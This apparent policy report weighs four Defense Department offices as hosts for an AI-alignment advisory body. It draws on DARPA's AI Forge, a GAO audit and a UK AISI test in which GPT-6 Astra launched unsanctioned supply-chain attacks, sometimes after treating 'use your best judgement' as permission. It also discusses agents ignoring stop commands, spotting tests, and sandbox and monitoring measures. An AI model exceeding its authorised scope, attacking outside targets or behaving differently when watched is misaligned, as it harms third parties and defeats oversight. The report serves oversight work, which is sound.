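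DARPA started a newer programme, CLARA, in early 2026 to build AI that combines machine learning with automated reasoning, in which software draws conclusions through logical steps that people can check. *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026) reports that companies usually add a reasoning tool to a language model after building it, which DARPA officials think gives weak assurance. If CLARA succeeds, the department could one day buy systems that are easier to verify, but the programme would do little for the commercial models that troops already use on GenAI.mil.

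### The AI Action Plan and AI Forge

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended a DARPA-led programme on interpretability (the study of why a model behaves as it does), control (keeping a model within its operators' intentions) and adversarial robustness (resistance to attack). According to Breaking Defense, the plan argued that engineers often cannot explain a model's output, which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. Joe O'Brien, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, welcomed the idea but wanted the programme to include subjects that companies neglect, such as interactions among several AI agents.

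The result was AI Forge, which DARPA developed with the National Science Foundation and the Commerce Department's AI center. In January 2026 the organizers brought eight leading AI companies together with chief AI officers from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies to agree on research problems. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), published in June, sets out 15 of them, including O'Brien's multi-agent problem.

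Several of the problems concern loss of control, though DARPA does not use the term. One is how to build "sandboxes", sealed environments that limit what an agent can do. DARPA tells researchers to assume that the agent may be untrustworthy because its goals have diverged from its operator's. Checking every action in advance would be too slow, so DARPA suggests requiring prior approval only for the riskiest ones. Another problem is how to intervene while an agent is working, for example by automatically taking away its tools. A third is that capable agents can learn to recognise when they are being tested, as Anthropic found with Claude Sonnet 4.5. DARPA wants evaluations that test for deception and estimate the risk of rare catastrophes as well as average performance.

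Universities do the research, and Riverside Research, a non-profit, runs the competition. A governing council chooses the winners after applicants present their ideas at a "pitch day". Each project lasts 12 months, and the first round capped budgets at $1.5 million, according to *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, which operates the programme's online platform. In late August 2026 the page listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results.

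The organisers revised the agenda within months. For the programme's second round, they added a fourth subject, AI assurance, and a question about how to control AI systems that do research on their own, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*. DARPA plans to update the problems every six months, so scientists who noticed a new kind of failure could soon put it before researchers.

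AI Forge could also reach military users, since its government sponsors include the AI office, Cyber Command and several of the services. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post sharing DARPA's call on the forum LessWrong, describes the programme as a crucial step towards getting alignment research into military use. This is still a hope, because a successful demonstration does not oblige a sponsor to buy anything.

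The programme would be a poor place to investigate a classified warning. Its projects must count as fundamental research, which scientists ordinarily publish, and DARPA expects researchers to release their work under open-source licences. Federally funded research centres cannot take part, which excludes Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute. The advisory body would need a separate contract to test a fault in a military system.

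### The ISAT study group

Outside scientists already advise DARPA through the Information Science and Technology (ISAT) study group. DARPA created it in 1987 to give its technology offices an independent view of computing research, according to Berkeley Lab's *Sean Peisert Named to DARPA ISAT Study Group*. Its members, about 30 in all, join by invitation for three years. Their main task is to alert DARPA to possible technological surprises, which the agency has tried to prevent since the Soviet Union launched Sputnik (ASU, 2020). *CCC Council Member Pamela Wisniewski Appointed to DARPA ISAT Study Group* (Jean-Charles, 2024) shows that the group was still taking new members in 2024.

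ISAT chooses its study topics on an annual cycle. Illinois ECE's *Todd Coleman joins prestigious ISAT study* describes nominations in summer, selection in autumn or early winter, and studies the following spring and early summer. The group runs three large studies a year and does not make them public. Each member is expected to propose leading or co-leading at least one study during their three-year term.

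This gives ISAT's members more initiative than an alignment panel of the Science, Technology and Innovation Board would have, because the board needs a written order before it can start work. An ISAT member worried about agents that evade shutdown could nominate the subject. But if the member had the idea in July, the study would finish about a year later, and it would be written to help DARPA decide what to research next. It would not help a commander deciding whether to connect an agent to a network next week.

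DARPA could model the advisory body on ISAT, whose invited members propose their own studies. The body would also need a regular supply of military test results and permission to report between studies. Without these, it would mostly duplicate ISAT.

### Testing a warning

DARPA's main advantage as a host is that it could test a disputed warning by experiment. Suppose the scientists read that a battle-management agent ignored a stop command in 4 of 200 test runs, and the project leader replies that the test was unrealistic. A DARPA manager could pay two teams to repeat the test separately. One team might change the wording of the command and the agent's task, while the other checked the model's internal activity for signs that it had detected a test.

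The leader's objection would be much weaker if both teams saw the agent ignore the command. If the behaviour disappeared once someone fixed a bug in the test software, the scientists could withdraw their warning before it damaged their reputation. A group that only reads other people's test reports can't make these checks. DARPA's managers would also know which teams could do the work and whether the results were sound, so project leaders would find it harder to dismiss the finding as outsiders' opinion.

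The difficulty is time, since even AI Forge's "fast-paced" projects last a year, while Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of release. Experiments would help most with faults that recur from one model to the next, such as a tendency to behave better during tests. To start work within days on a fault in a single model, the scientists would need money already set aside and teams already cleared.

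DARPA also faces somewhat less pressure to deploy AI. Hegseth gave the 30-day target to the AI office, and DARPA's managers do not have to report the number of chatbot users to him each month. Some pressure remains, though, because Michael reviews DARPA every year by its effect on warfighting advantage. AI Forge rests on the hypothesis that research on reliability can speed up the adoption of AI, according to DARPA's *AI Forge* web page. This hypothesis may well be true, and it makes safety research easier to defend in the department, but it would be less helpful to scientists whose experiments suggested that the department should not adopt a system at all.

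### Judging technology that DARPA funds

DARPA would also be asking the group to assess risks in work the agency funds. Its AI Cyber Challenge produced systems that find and repair flaws in real software, and DARPA has made them publicly available. They should make networks safer, but an agent that can find flaws is also better equipped to escape through them. A good adviser would study both effects, but the programme's manager would naturally prefer to hear about the security benefits.

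The June report contains a clearer example. Some AI systems keep learning from new data after deployment. This continual learning helps them adapt, but it also means that the results of their last safety test may no longer apply. DARPA acknowledges serious security problems, yet takes the position that "the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks" and asks researchers to solve the problems. An advisory body might study the same evidence and decide that the department should ban continual learning in agents with access to weapons, which would contradict its host's published position.

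The AI companies could have a similar influence. They helped choose AI Forge's problems, and DARPA invites them to help shape the tools that will verify the next generation of AI. The companies know their models best, so leaving them out would make the research worse. The advisory body should still choose its own questions, because a company has little reason to suggest an experiment that could lead to it losing a contract.

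DARPA's practice of ending programmes is another risk. An advisory body set up as an ordinary programme would have an end date from the start, and its records and members might scatter just as the department came to depend on them. A longer contract would help, but DARPA's director could still end it, as Tony Tether ended JASON's in 2002.

### Evidence without authority

If DARPA's experiments confirmed that an agent ignores stop commands, the agency's director could change the research programme immediately, but could not order the Air Force to disconnect the agent or the AI office to withdraw it. The finding would have to go up to Michael, and on to the Secretary's office if a combatant commander had to act. So although DARPA is the best of the four hosts for checking whether a warning is true, it is a poor one for getting the warning to the person who must decide.

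The advisory body could sit in another office and still use DARPA's experiments. The department could set aside a small DARPA fund for tests that the body's scientists request, and put cleared teams under contract in advance. The agreement should require DARPA to send the results to the scientists and to the official responsible for the AI agent being tested at the same time. DARPA's managers could then concentrate on the experiment, and the official would have the evidence before deciding whether to keep it running.

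## Inside the department's AI office

The department's AI office supplies much of the AI that troops use, so unlike DARPA, it could often withdraw a faulty AI agent. Scientists who worked there would be close to the systems and might notice a fault first. But Cameron Stanley, the head of the office, is responsible for getting people to use AI, and many of the scientists' warnings would be about his own office's products.

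### What the office does

The office supplies AI tools, writes AI policy and oversees the safe use of AI. It has the main responsibility for developing and deploying AI across the department, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published on 14 October 2026 as GAO-27-107837. It also leads Responsible AI, the department's approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy, although the military services and defense agencies do much of that work.

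Its best-known products are GenAI.mil and the Maven Smart System. GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and the department added military versions of ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026. Maven began in 2017 as a project to find objects in images and video. Palantir built the current system, which has more than 100,000 users and helps commanders direct forces and combine intelligence.

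Much of the work on GenAI.mil is routine. Fortune (2026) quoted Michael as saying that AI could draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. A chatbot that drafts a report can make mistakes, but it has fewer ways to escape human control than an agent, which can also take actions. Staff had already created 100,000 agents on the platform by April, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026). James Mazol, the deputy undersecretary for research and engineering, said in September that the department would also put the newest commercial models on its secret and top secret networks.

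The scientists would want to know which tools those agents can use and whether any agent has tried to exceed its permissions. The office that runs the platform is the most likely place to find those records. A body in the Secretary's office could demand them, but it would first have to know which records to ask for.

Stanley worries that the department lacks the computing power for its growing use of AI. "AI is getting put into everything. That scares me, mainly because of capacity," he said in September. He wants staff to use models that are the right size for each task. The scientists could also support this, because a model with fewer abilities is usually easier to contain.

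### How fast GenAI.mil has grown

Officials often cite the number of people using GenAI.mil as a sign of progress, but their figures are not all consistent. Michael said usage had grown from 80,000 people in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, according to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*. Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, gave the same figures but described the 1.5 million as daily users. That description is probably wrong, because Mazol counted only about 500,000 people in September who seemed to use generative AI nearly every day.

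Mazol also used the 80,000 figure differently, as the number of people in the department using generative AI when the second Trump administration began, almost a year before GenAI.mil opened. They relied on models built by the Air Force's research laboratory and others.

*GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reported the total at the start of July. It had barely changed by 31 August, when the department announced more than 1.7 million unique users since the launch, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. Stanley then claimed more than 2 million users in a single week, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). Mazol had given the lower total a day earlier, so the two officials may have been counting different things, such as people and log-ins.

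| Date | Users | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 80,000 | Michael, in ChatAI |
| June 2026 | 1.5 million | Michael, in ChatAI |
| 2 July 2026 | Almost 1.7 million | Kelley |
| 31 August 2026 | More than 1.7 million | Department announcement, in MeriTalk |
| 22 September 2026 | 1.7 million, about 500,000 of them heavy users | Mazol, in Harper |
| 23 September 2026 | More than 2 million in one week | Stanley, in Graham |

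Even by the lowest September figure, more than half of the department's three million staff have tried the platform. If Stanley suspended a popular model because of a few worrying test results, hundreds of thousands of people could lose a tool they use every day, and the figures he reports to his superiors would get worse.

### The audit of October 2026

To examine how the department puts Responsible AI into practice, GAO surveyed ten parts of it between 12 June and 14 August 2025. It asked each about one use of AI, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post summarising the audit, lists the ten as the five armed services in the department, Cyber Command, Special Operations Command, two intelligence agencies and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. GAO cautioned that their answers may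 not apply to the whole department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and probably had more.

Six of the ten had identified risks in using their system in operations. Seven expected someone to monitor their system's output continuously after deployment, and three did not know. Four said no requirements for their system matched the department's six Responsible AI tenets, which stress oversight, testing and monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, told NPR that some projects were at an early stage, so they may still close these gaps. She also explained that the tenets are not rules. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," she said in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

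Two of the written answers are directly relevant to loss of control. The Marine Corps said Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where Mazol wants to put more of the newest models. The Air Force said companies did not reveal enough about the data, algorithms or characteristics of their models. Scientists with security clearances could help with both problems if the office gave them a classified place to run tests and the companies agreed to share details.

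The department's existing forum for difficulties like these is the Responsible AI Working Council, which has brought the services and agencies together since May 2021 but did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other work, including guidance on generative AI, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for instance, was setting up its own oversight and had trouble learning how others had done it.

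The council has resumed meeting, but it has no charter defining its members' duties or how often they must meet, and GAO warned that it could lapse again. It lapsed in 2024 because its organisers were busy, not because anyone decided to close it. An alignment advisory body that depended on the same few staff for meeting rooms, agendas and test reports could stop working for the same reason.

The Responsible AI Division, which organises the council, is very small. A 2023 memo authorised ten posts, including one for an AI ethicist, but the office had filled only three by February 2026. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the others while the office reorganised after its move under Michael. According to the office's records, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were incomplete in April.

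The division has other purposes besides safety. Officials told GAO that its task is to speed up adoption by building trust through testing and monitoring, and to streamline "policy/regulatory barriers". There is a good argument for combining these aims. Owen Daniels, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Military Times that responsible AI should mean the same as AI that works in operations, and careful tests give commanders grounds to trust a good system. But the division's stated task gives little guidance on what to do if tests show that the department should stop using a system.

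### What the department has agreed to do

GAO recommended that the AI office issue a charter for the council that sets out roles, responsibilities and how often it meets, and that the office address the division's staffing needs. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* explains that a functioning council could resolve problems such as conflicting interpretations of the guidance.

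The department agreed with both recommendations by email. A GAO representative told NPR that it had carried out neither by 22 October, but that was only eight days after they were published. The department's record on earlier GAO recommendations is mixed. In March 2024 the office carried out one by issuing guidance on how to review its AI strategy every year. In 2023 GAO recommended that the department decide who is responsible for identifying its AI workforce. The department partly agreed and sent a plan in August 2024, but the work was still unfinished in May 2026. GAO has now suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to do it.

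On 21 September, Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote that recent events had increased their concern that the department was putting adoption ahead of "effective governance". Congress could settle the staffing question by funding the division's posts and requiring the office to fill them. The same approach would be useful for the advisory body, because its authorised posts would have no effect until they were filled.

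### The model assessment team

Congress gave the AI office a further safety task in section 1533 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026. The law requires a cross-functional team to set common standards for assessing AI models. Stanley leads the team, whose other members represent the research undersecretary, the department's chief information officer, and the AI, information and acquisition chiefs of the military services. The combatant commands and the Joint Staff also take part. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, includes the text as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025).

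| Deadline | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | The Secretary forms the team |
| 1 January 2027 | The Secretary names offices to lead on particular uses of AI |
| 1 June 2027 | The team completes its assessment framework and governance structure |
| 1 January 2028 | The Secretary finishes assessing all major AI systems |
| 31 December 2030 | The team ends, and another part of the department takes over its duties |

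It is unclear whether Hegseth formed the team by June 2026. The department must brief the congressional defense committees within 30 days of completing each of the first four steps, but the law does not require a briefing when the department misses a deadline.

The team's framework must include standards for model performance, documentation of how developers built the models, and testing procedures. It must also cover security, how often to validate models, and how the department can use assessments by other federal agencies. The Commerce Department's AI centre could therefore supply some of these assessments.

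Section 1533 requires the framework to cover compliance with "ethical principles", though it does not mention loss of control. If the team adopts the department's 2020 principles, every major system would need an assessment of its off switch. But the law does not specify which principles to use, so Hegseth could replace the 2020 principles with weaker ones.

The definition of a major system leaves out some of the most worrying cases. A system counts only if it has at least 500 users a year and could seriously affect an important information system. GenAI.mil and Maven would probably qualify. An agent that 30 cyber specialists use to break into foreign networks would have too few users, even though its abilities might be far more dangerous than those of a chatbot with a million users. The definition also excludes systems used only for research or testing. The OpenAI agents that broke into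 Hugging Face in July were being tested, so a military system that caused a similar accident could be exempt from the required assessments.

### A route into deployment decisions

Section 1533 could give the advisory body indirect influence over deployment. The team has to develop a process for submitting, reviewing and approving uses of AI, and that process could require a written opinion from the scientists before anyone approved an agent that can change files or run commands on a military network. The people deciding on a system would then receive any warning before troops began to depend on it.

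The scientists could also help write the tests. For example, they might propose that an evaluator order an agent to stop mid-task, vary the wording of the order, and record how often the agent continues. The team could set stricter limits for an agent that selects targets than for one that books travel, because the law requires the team to match the depth of an assessment to the risk of each use.

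But neither role is guaranteed. The law reserves no place for outside scientists. Hegseth can add other "components" of the department to the team, and an official from the advisory body's host office might have to represent the scientists. The law also does not require a system to pass its assessment before the department uses it, or require the department to withdraw a system that fails, so a general could keep a system despite a poor result.

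The Barrier Removal Board might weaken the process further. It cannot waive the statutory assessments, but it could probably waive an individual test, such as the stop-command test, because the team would have chosen that test under its own authority. Congress could prevent this by writing the most important tests into law, but it would then have to update them as models changed.

It was similarly unclear how much authority the office's early governing council had. In 2022 the office began to run a council of four-star officers and officials that could take issues to the Deputy Secretary. FedScoop's *Pentagon elevates key AI governance body* reported that Greg Allen, a former official at the office's predecessor, welcomed the council but wondered when it would make decisions instead of recommendations. Margaret Palmieri, then the office's deputy chief, replied that it was ready to make any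 decisions the Deputy Secretary delegated. The scientists need to know whether Stanley's team can make decisions or only recommendations before they can judge how much their advice to it would matter.

### Whether the move under Michael helped

The office first reported directly to the deputy secretary. Kathleen Hicks, who announced the office while in that position, later said this arrangement would produce an "empowered" office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. When the office moved under Michael in 2025, former officials feared that it was being demoted.

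Andrew Mapes, the office's second-in-command, said in May 2026 that the move had instead let the office "move much more quickly" and concentrate on delivering AI, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). The rapid growth of GenAI.mil, which opened less than four months after the move, is consistent with his view, but Hegseth's orders to speed up and the arrival of better commercial models could also explain it. Mapes works for Michael, so he would find it hard to criticise the move in public.

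The evidence on safety is less encouraging, since officials cited the reorganisation as a reason for leaving the Responsible AI posts empty. But the office had struggled with oversight before the move. The working council stopped meeting while the office still reported to the Deputy Secretary, and resumed the month the office moved. The DoD Inspector General also found that two key policy documents were still drafts in June 2024, so other parts of the department were unsure what the office was responsible for. Reporting directly to the Deputy Secretary had not solved these problems, and restoring that arrangement would not be enough to protect a group of scientists.

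### Who is in charge of Maven

After renaming the office in November 2026, the department redesigned the office's public website and removed most details about who works there. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the leadership page now lists only Stanley and Mapes. Spokespeople would not say who directs Maven. An anonymous source said that Army Colonel Molly Solsbury no longer directed it and that several other senior posts were vacant.

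"Who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail," Savan Kong, a former department official, told Vincent. Scientists inside the office could ask who runs it, but a company engineer or congressional aide who had found a fault would have more trouble reaching the right person. The vacancies, if the source is correct, would be a bigger problem than the website, because even scientists with an excellent case need someone with the authority to change Maven and the time to read their report.

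### Reporting faults in its own product

An office that runs a system can fix it quickly. If the scientists found that a type of agent on GenAI.mil sometimes kept working after a user told it to stop, Stanley's staff could check the records, reproduce the fault and switch off that type of agent, perhaps on the same day. None of the other hosts could do all of this itself.

But Stanley might prefer to fix the fault quietly. He could have an honest reason, since publicity might help an enemy exploit it. A quiet repair would protect people on GenAI.mil, but the Air Force might be using the same model in another system and would not know to look for the fault. The office also cannot withdraw a model that a service has bought for itself, so it would have to tell the service about the fault and persuade it to act.

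Scientists on Stanley's staff would depend on him for their posts, data and next assignments. Organisations do sometimes report faults in their own products, as Sandia's engineers did with nuclear weapons, but those engineers did not work for the defense officials they were warning.

If the department put the advisory body in the AI office, it should let the scientists send a serious finding to Feinberg and to every unit using the affected model without waiting for Stanley's approval. It should also change what the office measures. Stanley's monthly report could count the faults his staff found and fixed, alongside how quickly they deployed new systems. He would then have a result to show Michael when the scientists found a problem, even if fixing it meant missing a deployment target.

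## One warning followed through each of the four offices

A warning from the advisory body would take a different route through each of the four offices, and on some routes it would probably arrive after troops had started using the model. A finding that the UK government published in September 2026 is a good test case.

### The UK finding

On 28 September, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its assigned task. AISI had asked the model only to complete a difficult cybersecurity test, but in 29.2 percent of runs it also tried to insert malicious code into outside software projects (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 6.3 percent of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did, though AISI gave it fewer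 tests.

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release and simulated every action, so the model harmed no real systems. The testers also switched off the OpenAI safeguards that normally block such attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that they wanted to measure what the model would attempt if nothing intervened.

Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, measured the 29.2 percent rate by running 100 scenarios designed to bring out the behaviour five times each. The figure is therefore not an estimate of how often the model would do this in everyday use. Their main concern is that the model may have recognised the simulation and behaved differently because of it. They think this may explain some of the attacks, but they still find the behaviour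 worrying. They had modelled the test on real incidents, including one in AISI's own cyber testing.

Clearer instructions greatly reduced attacks. For the ten scenarios that had most often led to attacks, AISI added a sentence telling the model that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Without the extra sentence, the model asked the operator for permission at least once in 82 percent of runs of these scenarios. An automated reply always told it to use its best judgement, and in 44 percent of runs it treated this as permission.

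AISI also recommends sealed test environments and monitoring. But it warns that these could become less reliable as models get better at escaping, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

An official deciding whether to delay the model would also hear from its developer. In its 3 September safety report, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Its evidence included a simulation using more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding tool. In a separate safety overview, OpenAI said the model was much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic browsing and office work.

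OpenAI and AISI could both be right. A model may behave better in routine work but worse on a hard cyber task after several failed attempts, which is the situation AISI simulated. A project leader who wanted the model would cite OpenAI's results, and the scientists would have to explain why a cyber unit should give more weight to AISI's.

### Illustration: a similar finding about a military model

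This section applies the real powers of the four offices to an invented case. A military cyber unit wants to use a newly released model as an agent that searches for weaknesses in the department's networks. When the advisory body tests the model in simulation, the model attacks out-of-scope targets in about a quarter of the runs, compared with one in twenty for the unit's current model. The body's scientists advise the department to delay the new model for 30 days while they repeat the test with clearer instructions and a person answering the model's requests for permission.

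Hegseth's AI strategy does not name anyone whose job is to delay a model, so the outcome would depend on the ordinary authority of whoever read the finding.

**In the Secretary's office**, Deputy Secretary Feinberg would probably read the warning first. He receives the monthly figures on deployment speed, but the strategy sets no speed target for him. He could tell the AI office and the services to wait, and Hegseth could give the same order to combatant commanders. Either of them, or an aide who decides what reaches their desks, could also shelve the report. If both men rejected the advice, the scientists would have nobody else in the department to turn to.

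**Under the research undersecretary**, Michael would be the first official to read the warning, unless the scientists were a panel of the Science, Technology and Innovation Board, in which case the full board would discuss it first. Michael is close to the deployment targets, since he supervises the AI office and sees the progress of the seven priority projects every month. He could order the AI office to hold the model back that day, but not a combatant commander. He could shelve the finding by not signing the report, and the board could do so by postponing its vote.

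**At DARPA**, the finding would go to the agency's director and then to Michael. The director has less reason to worry about deployment speed than Michael or Stanley. Hegseth's strategy does not mention DARPA, although his order that every defense agency choose at least three AI projects to speed up presumably applied to it. But the director could not delay the model, and he could hold up the warning in good faith by asking for another experiment. If that took two months, the cyber unit would already be using the model when the results came in.

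**In the AI office**, Cameron Stanley would receive the finding. He would probably understand it quickly, since he led Project Maven and has worked at Amazon Web Services, according to ExecutiveGov. But his office is responsible for giving troops AI tools "at speed and scale", according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). It also has to meet the 30-day target. Stanley could keep the model off GenAI.mil on his own authority. He could also shelve the report, and Michael might never hear of it.

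The AI office would have the easiest access to evidence. Under the Department of War's AI strategy, it can direct the release of any department data to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security guidelines. Anyone who refuses one of its requests has seven days to justify the refusal to Michael. The strategy also required each service chief and combatant commander to name an AI integration lead to work with the office, so Stanley should already have a list of people to warn.

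### Would the warning arrive in time?

Suppose the military is due to start using the model 30 days after its public release. If the scientists get the model on release day and need 14 days to study it, they have 16 days left to persuade someone to delay its military use.

If the finding has to wait for a regular meeting, the chance that one takes place in time is the number of days left divided by the number of days between meetings. With 16 days left, that chance is about 18 percent (16/90) for a committee that meets every 90 days and about 53 percent (16/30) for a board that meets every 30 days.

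The average wait is half the time between meetings, or 45 days for the quarterly committee and 15 for the monthly board. On average, the committee would first discuss the finding on day 59, after the cyber unit had been using the model for 29 days. The board would discuss it on day 29, one day before the unit was due to start.

These figures assume that:

- meetings are evenly spaced and unrelated to the dates when companies release models;
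- the next meeting has the finding on its agenda, and officials decide that day;
- the cyber unit starts using the model on day 30.

The assumption about day 30 could be wrong in either direction. Hegseth ordered a schedule that "enables" use of the latest models within 30 days. A unit could start on day 10, before the study was finished. Officials could also wait until day 40 without clearly breaking the order.

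Fourteen days is realistic only if the scientists already have a suitable test. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network for its hardest hacking test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on its first try, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The advisory body would have to keep building new tests between releases to have one ready when the 14 days begin.

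Early access to the model would improve the odds considerably:

| Situation | Days left before military use | Chance a quarterly committee meets in time | Chance a monthly board meets in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access on release day, 14-day study | 16 | 18% | 53% |
| Access on release day, 21-day study | 9 | 10% | 30% |
| Access 14 days before release, 14-day study | 30 | 33% | 100% |
| Access 30 days before release, 14-day study | 46 | 51% | 100% |
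| Access 74 days before release, 14-day study | 90 | 100% | 100% |

AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra shows that a developer will sometimes give a government team this kind of access. OpenAI let the testers see the model's full written reasoning and run it without the cyber safeguards. The advisory body would need similar access.

Early testing helps only if officials get the results early. AISI published its report 25 days after OpenAI's safety report. If an official had counted the 30 days from 3 September and learned of the finding only when AISI published it, five days would have remained. The quarterly committee would have had about a 6 percent chance of meeting in that time, and the monthly board about a 17 percent chance. Some officials may have heard about the results privately before AISI published them.

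A developer can also use an early finding to stop a release. OpenAI scrapped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. If a company cancels a release, the department's 30-day period never begins. But the company applies its own standard, which may be too low for an agent on a military network.

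### A monthly board or an emergency meeting

The 53 percent chance applies to the department's monthly board, the Barrier Removal Board, which exists to remove delays. The AI Futures Steering Committee, whose duties are closer to the scientists' concern, has to meet only once a quarter. If the two schedules are unrelated, there is a 44 percent chance that only the board meets during the 16 days and about an 8 percent chance that only the committee does. A project leader who wants to overturn a delay is therefore more likely to get a hearing in time than the scientists who recommended it.

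An emergency meeting would remove most of this luck. If Feinberg called the steering committee together within three days, it could discuss the finding by day 17, leaving 13 days to carry out a decision. The Science, Technology and Innovation Board would find this harder because it usually has to give 15 days' public notice. A meeting announced on day 14 would take place on day 29, unless an official agreed that the case was urgent.

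Feinberg, Michael and Stanley can also act without a meeting, each within his own authority. The finding has to wait only if a charter sends it through a committee or if the official who reads it prefers to share the decision. The model would have to wait instead if the model assessment team required the scientists' written opinion before approving an agent.

Missing the 16 days would make it slower to stop using the model. Once several units use it, the department has to find and test replacements, which took months with Anthropic's models.

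### How the four hosts compare

There is no known published comparison of the four offices as hosts for such a body. The ratings below are judgements based on each office's formal powers and recent history, assuming that no statute protects the scientists.

| | Secretary's office | Research undersecretary | DARPA | AI office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the Secretary and his deputy | High: the scientists report to them directly | Medium: Michael reads the report first | Low: DARPA's director and Michael both come first | Low: Stanley and Michael both come first |
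| Access to systems and test records | Medium: it can demand any record, but must know what to ask for | Medium: Michael can get records from the AI office | Low: DARPA does not run the systems that troops use | High: it runs GenAI.mil and can direct the release of data |
| Technical skill | Low: the scientists would have to borrow testers | High: it employs engineers and sponsors research centres | High: its managers can pay expert teams to repeat a test | Medium: its staff know the systems, but most of its Responsible AI posts are empty |
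| Distance from deployment targets | Medium: Hegseth set the targets, but other officials have to meet them | Low: Michael is in charge of speeding up AI projects | High: the 30-day target belongs to another office | Very low: it has to meet the 30-day target |
| Power to act | High: the Secretary can give orders to the whole department | Medium: Michael can direct the AI office but not commanders | Low: the director controls only DARPA's research | Medium: Stanley can withdraw his own office's tools |
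| Ease of abolition | Easy: Hegseth closed the Office of Net Assessment by memo | Easy: a contract can lapse, as JASON's did in 2019 | Easy: DARPA's programmes normally end after a few years | Easy: the office eliminated a whole directorate in 2025 |

Some of these weaknesses matter more than others. The Secretary's office can pay for technical help, but money can't give DARPA the power to delay a model. Stanley could improve the AI office's score for distance from deployment targets by letting the scientists report to someone else, though their jobs would still depend on him. The body would be almost as easy to abolish in any one of the four offices as in the others, so Congress would need to protect the scientists wherever they worked.

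### Separating the studies from the reporting line

DARPA or a research centre could do the studies, and a statute could give the advisory body the right to send its findings directly to the Deputy Secretary. The invented case is a useful test of this arrangement.

A research centre would be better than DARPA for the 14-day study, because it could keep cleared staff and finished tests ready for each release. DARPA could use the time between releases to investigate questions that apply to many models, such as how much a model changes its behaviour when it recognises a simulation.

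On day 14 the scientists would send their finding to Feinberg, with copies to Michael and Stanley, who would need time to prepare a fix. If the statute gave Feinberg five days to answer in writing, he would reply by day 19, regardless of when a committee was due to meet. The cyber unit would then have 11 days to change its plans.

Feinberg might still reject the advice, and the statute would then produce little more than a written refusal that Congress could ask to see. But refusing in writing would make him responsible for the decision, which might lead him to read the finding more carefully.

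He might also not answer at all. Congress could require by statute that the model stay off military networks with internet access until he does, and the Barrier Removal Board could not waive a statutory rule. But this rule would give the scientists more than an advisory role, because they could hold up every new model by sending a warning about each one. Congress could limit the hold to ten days and allow it only for findings above an agreed threshold, such as any attack on an outside target after clear instructions. GPT-6 Astra would have crossed that threshold in AISI's tests.

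The scientists would also need records the AI office holds. If officials took seven days to justify refusing a request, half the study time would be gone. The statute should therefore list the records the scientists receive automatically for each model, including its planned permissions and network connections.

Funding is another weak point, because Michael could stop paying for studies at the research centres his office sponsors even if the scientists kept their legal right to write to Feinberg. Congress could prevent a repeat of JASON's 2019 funding trouble by giving the advisory body its own budget for studies or letting a second agency pay for them.

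The arrangement also has to allow for false alarms. Suppose the repeat tests show that the model attacked outside targets only because it knew they were simulated. The cyber unit would have gone a month without a better tool, and after two or three such mistakes Feinberg would have good reason to discount the next warning. The scientists could reduce this harm by asking for a narrower restriction. The unit could start using the model on an isolated network on day 30 and connect it to the internet only after the repeat tests.
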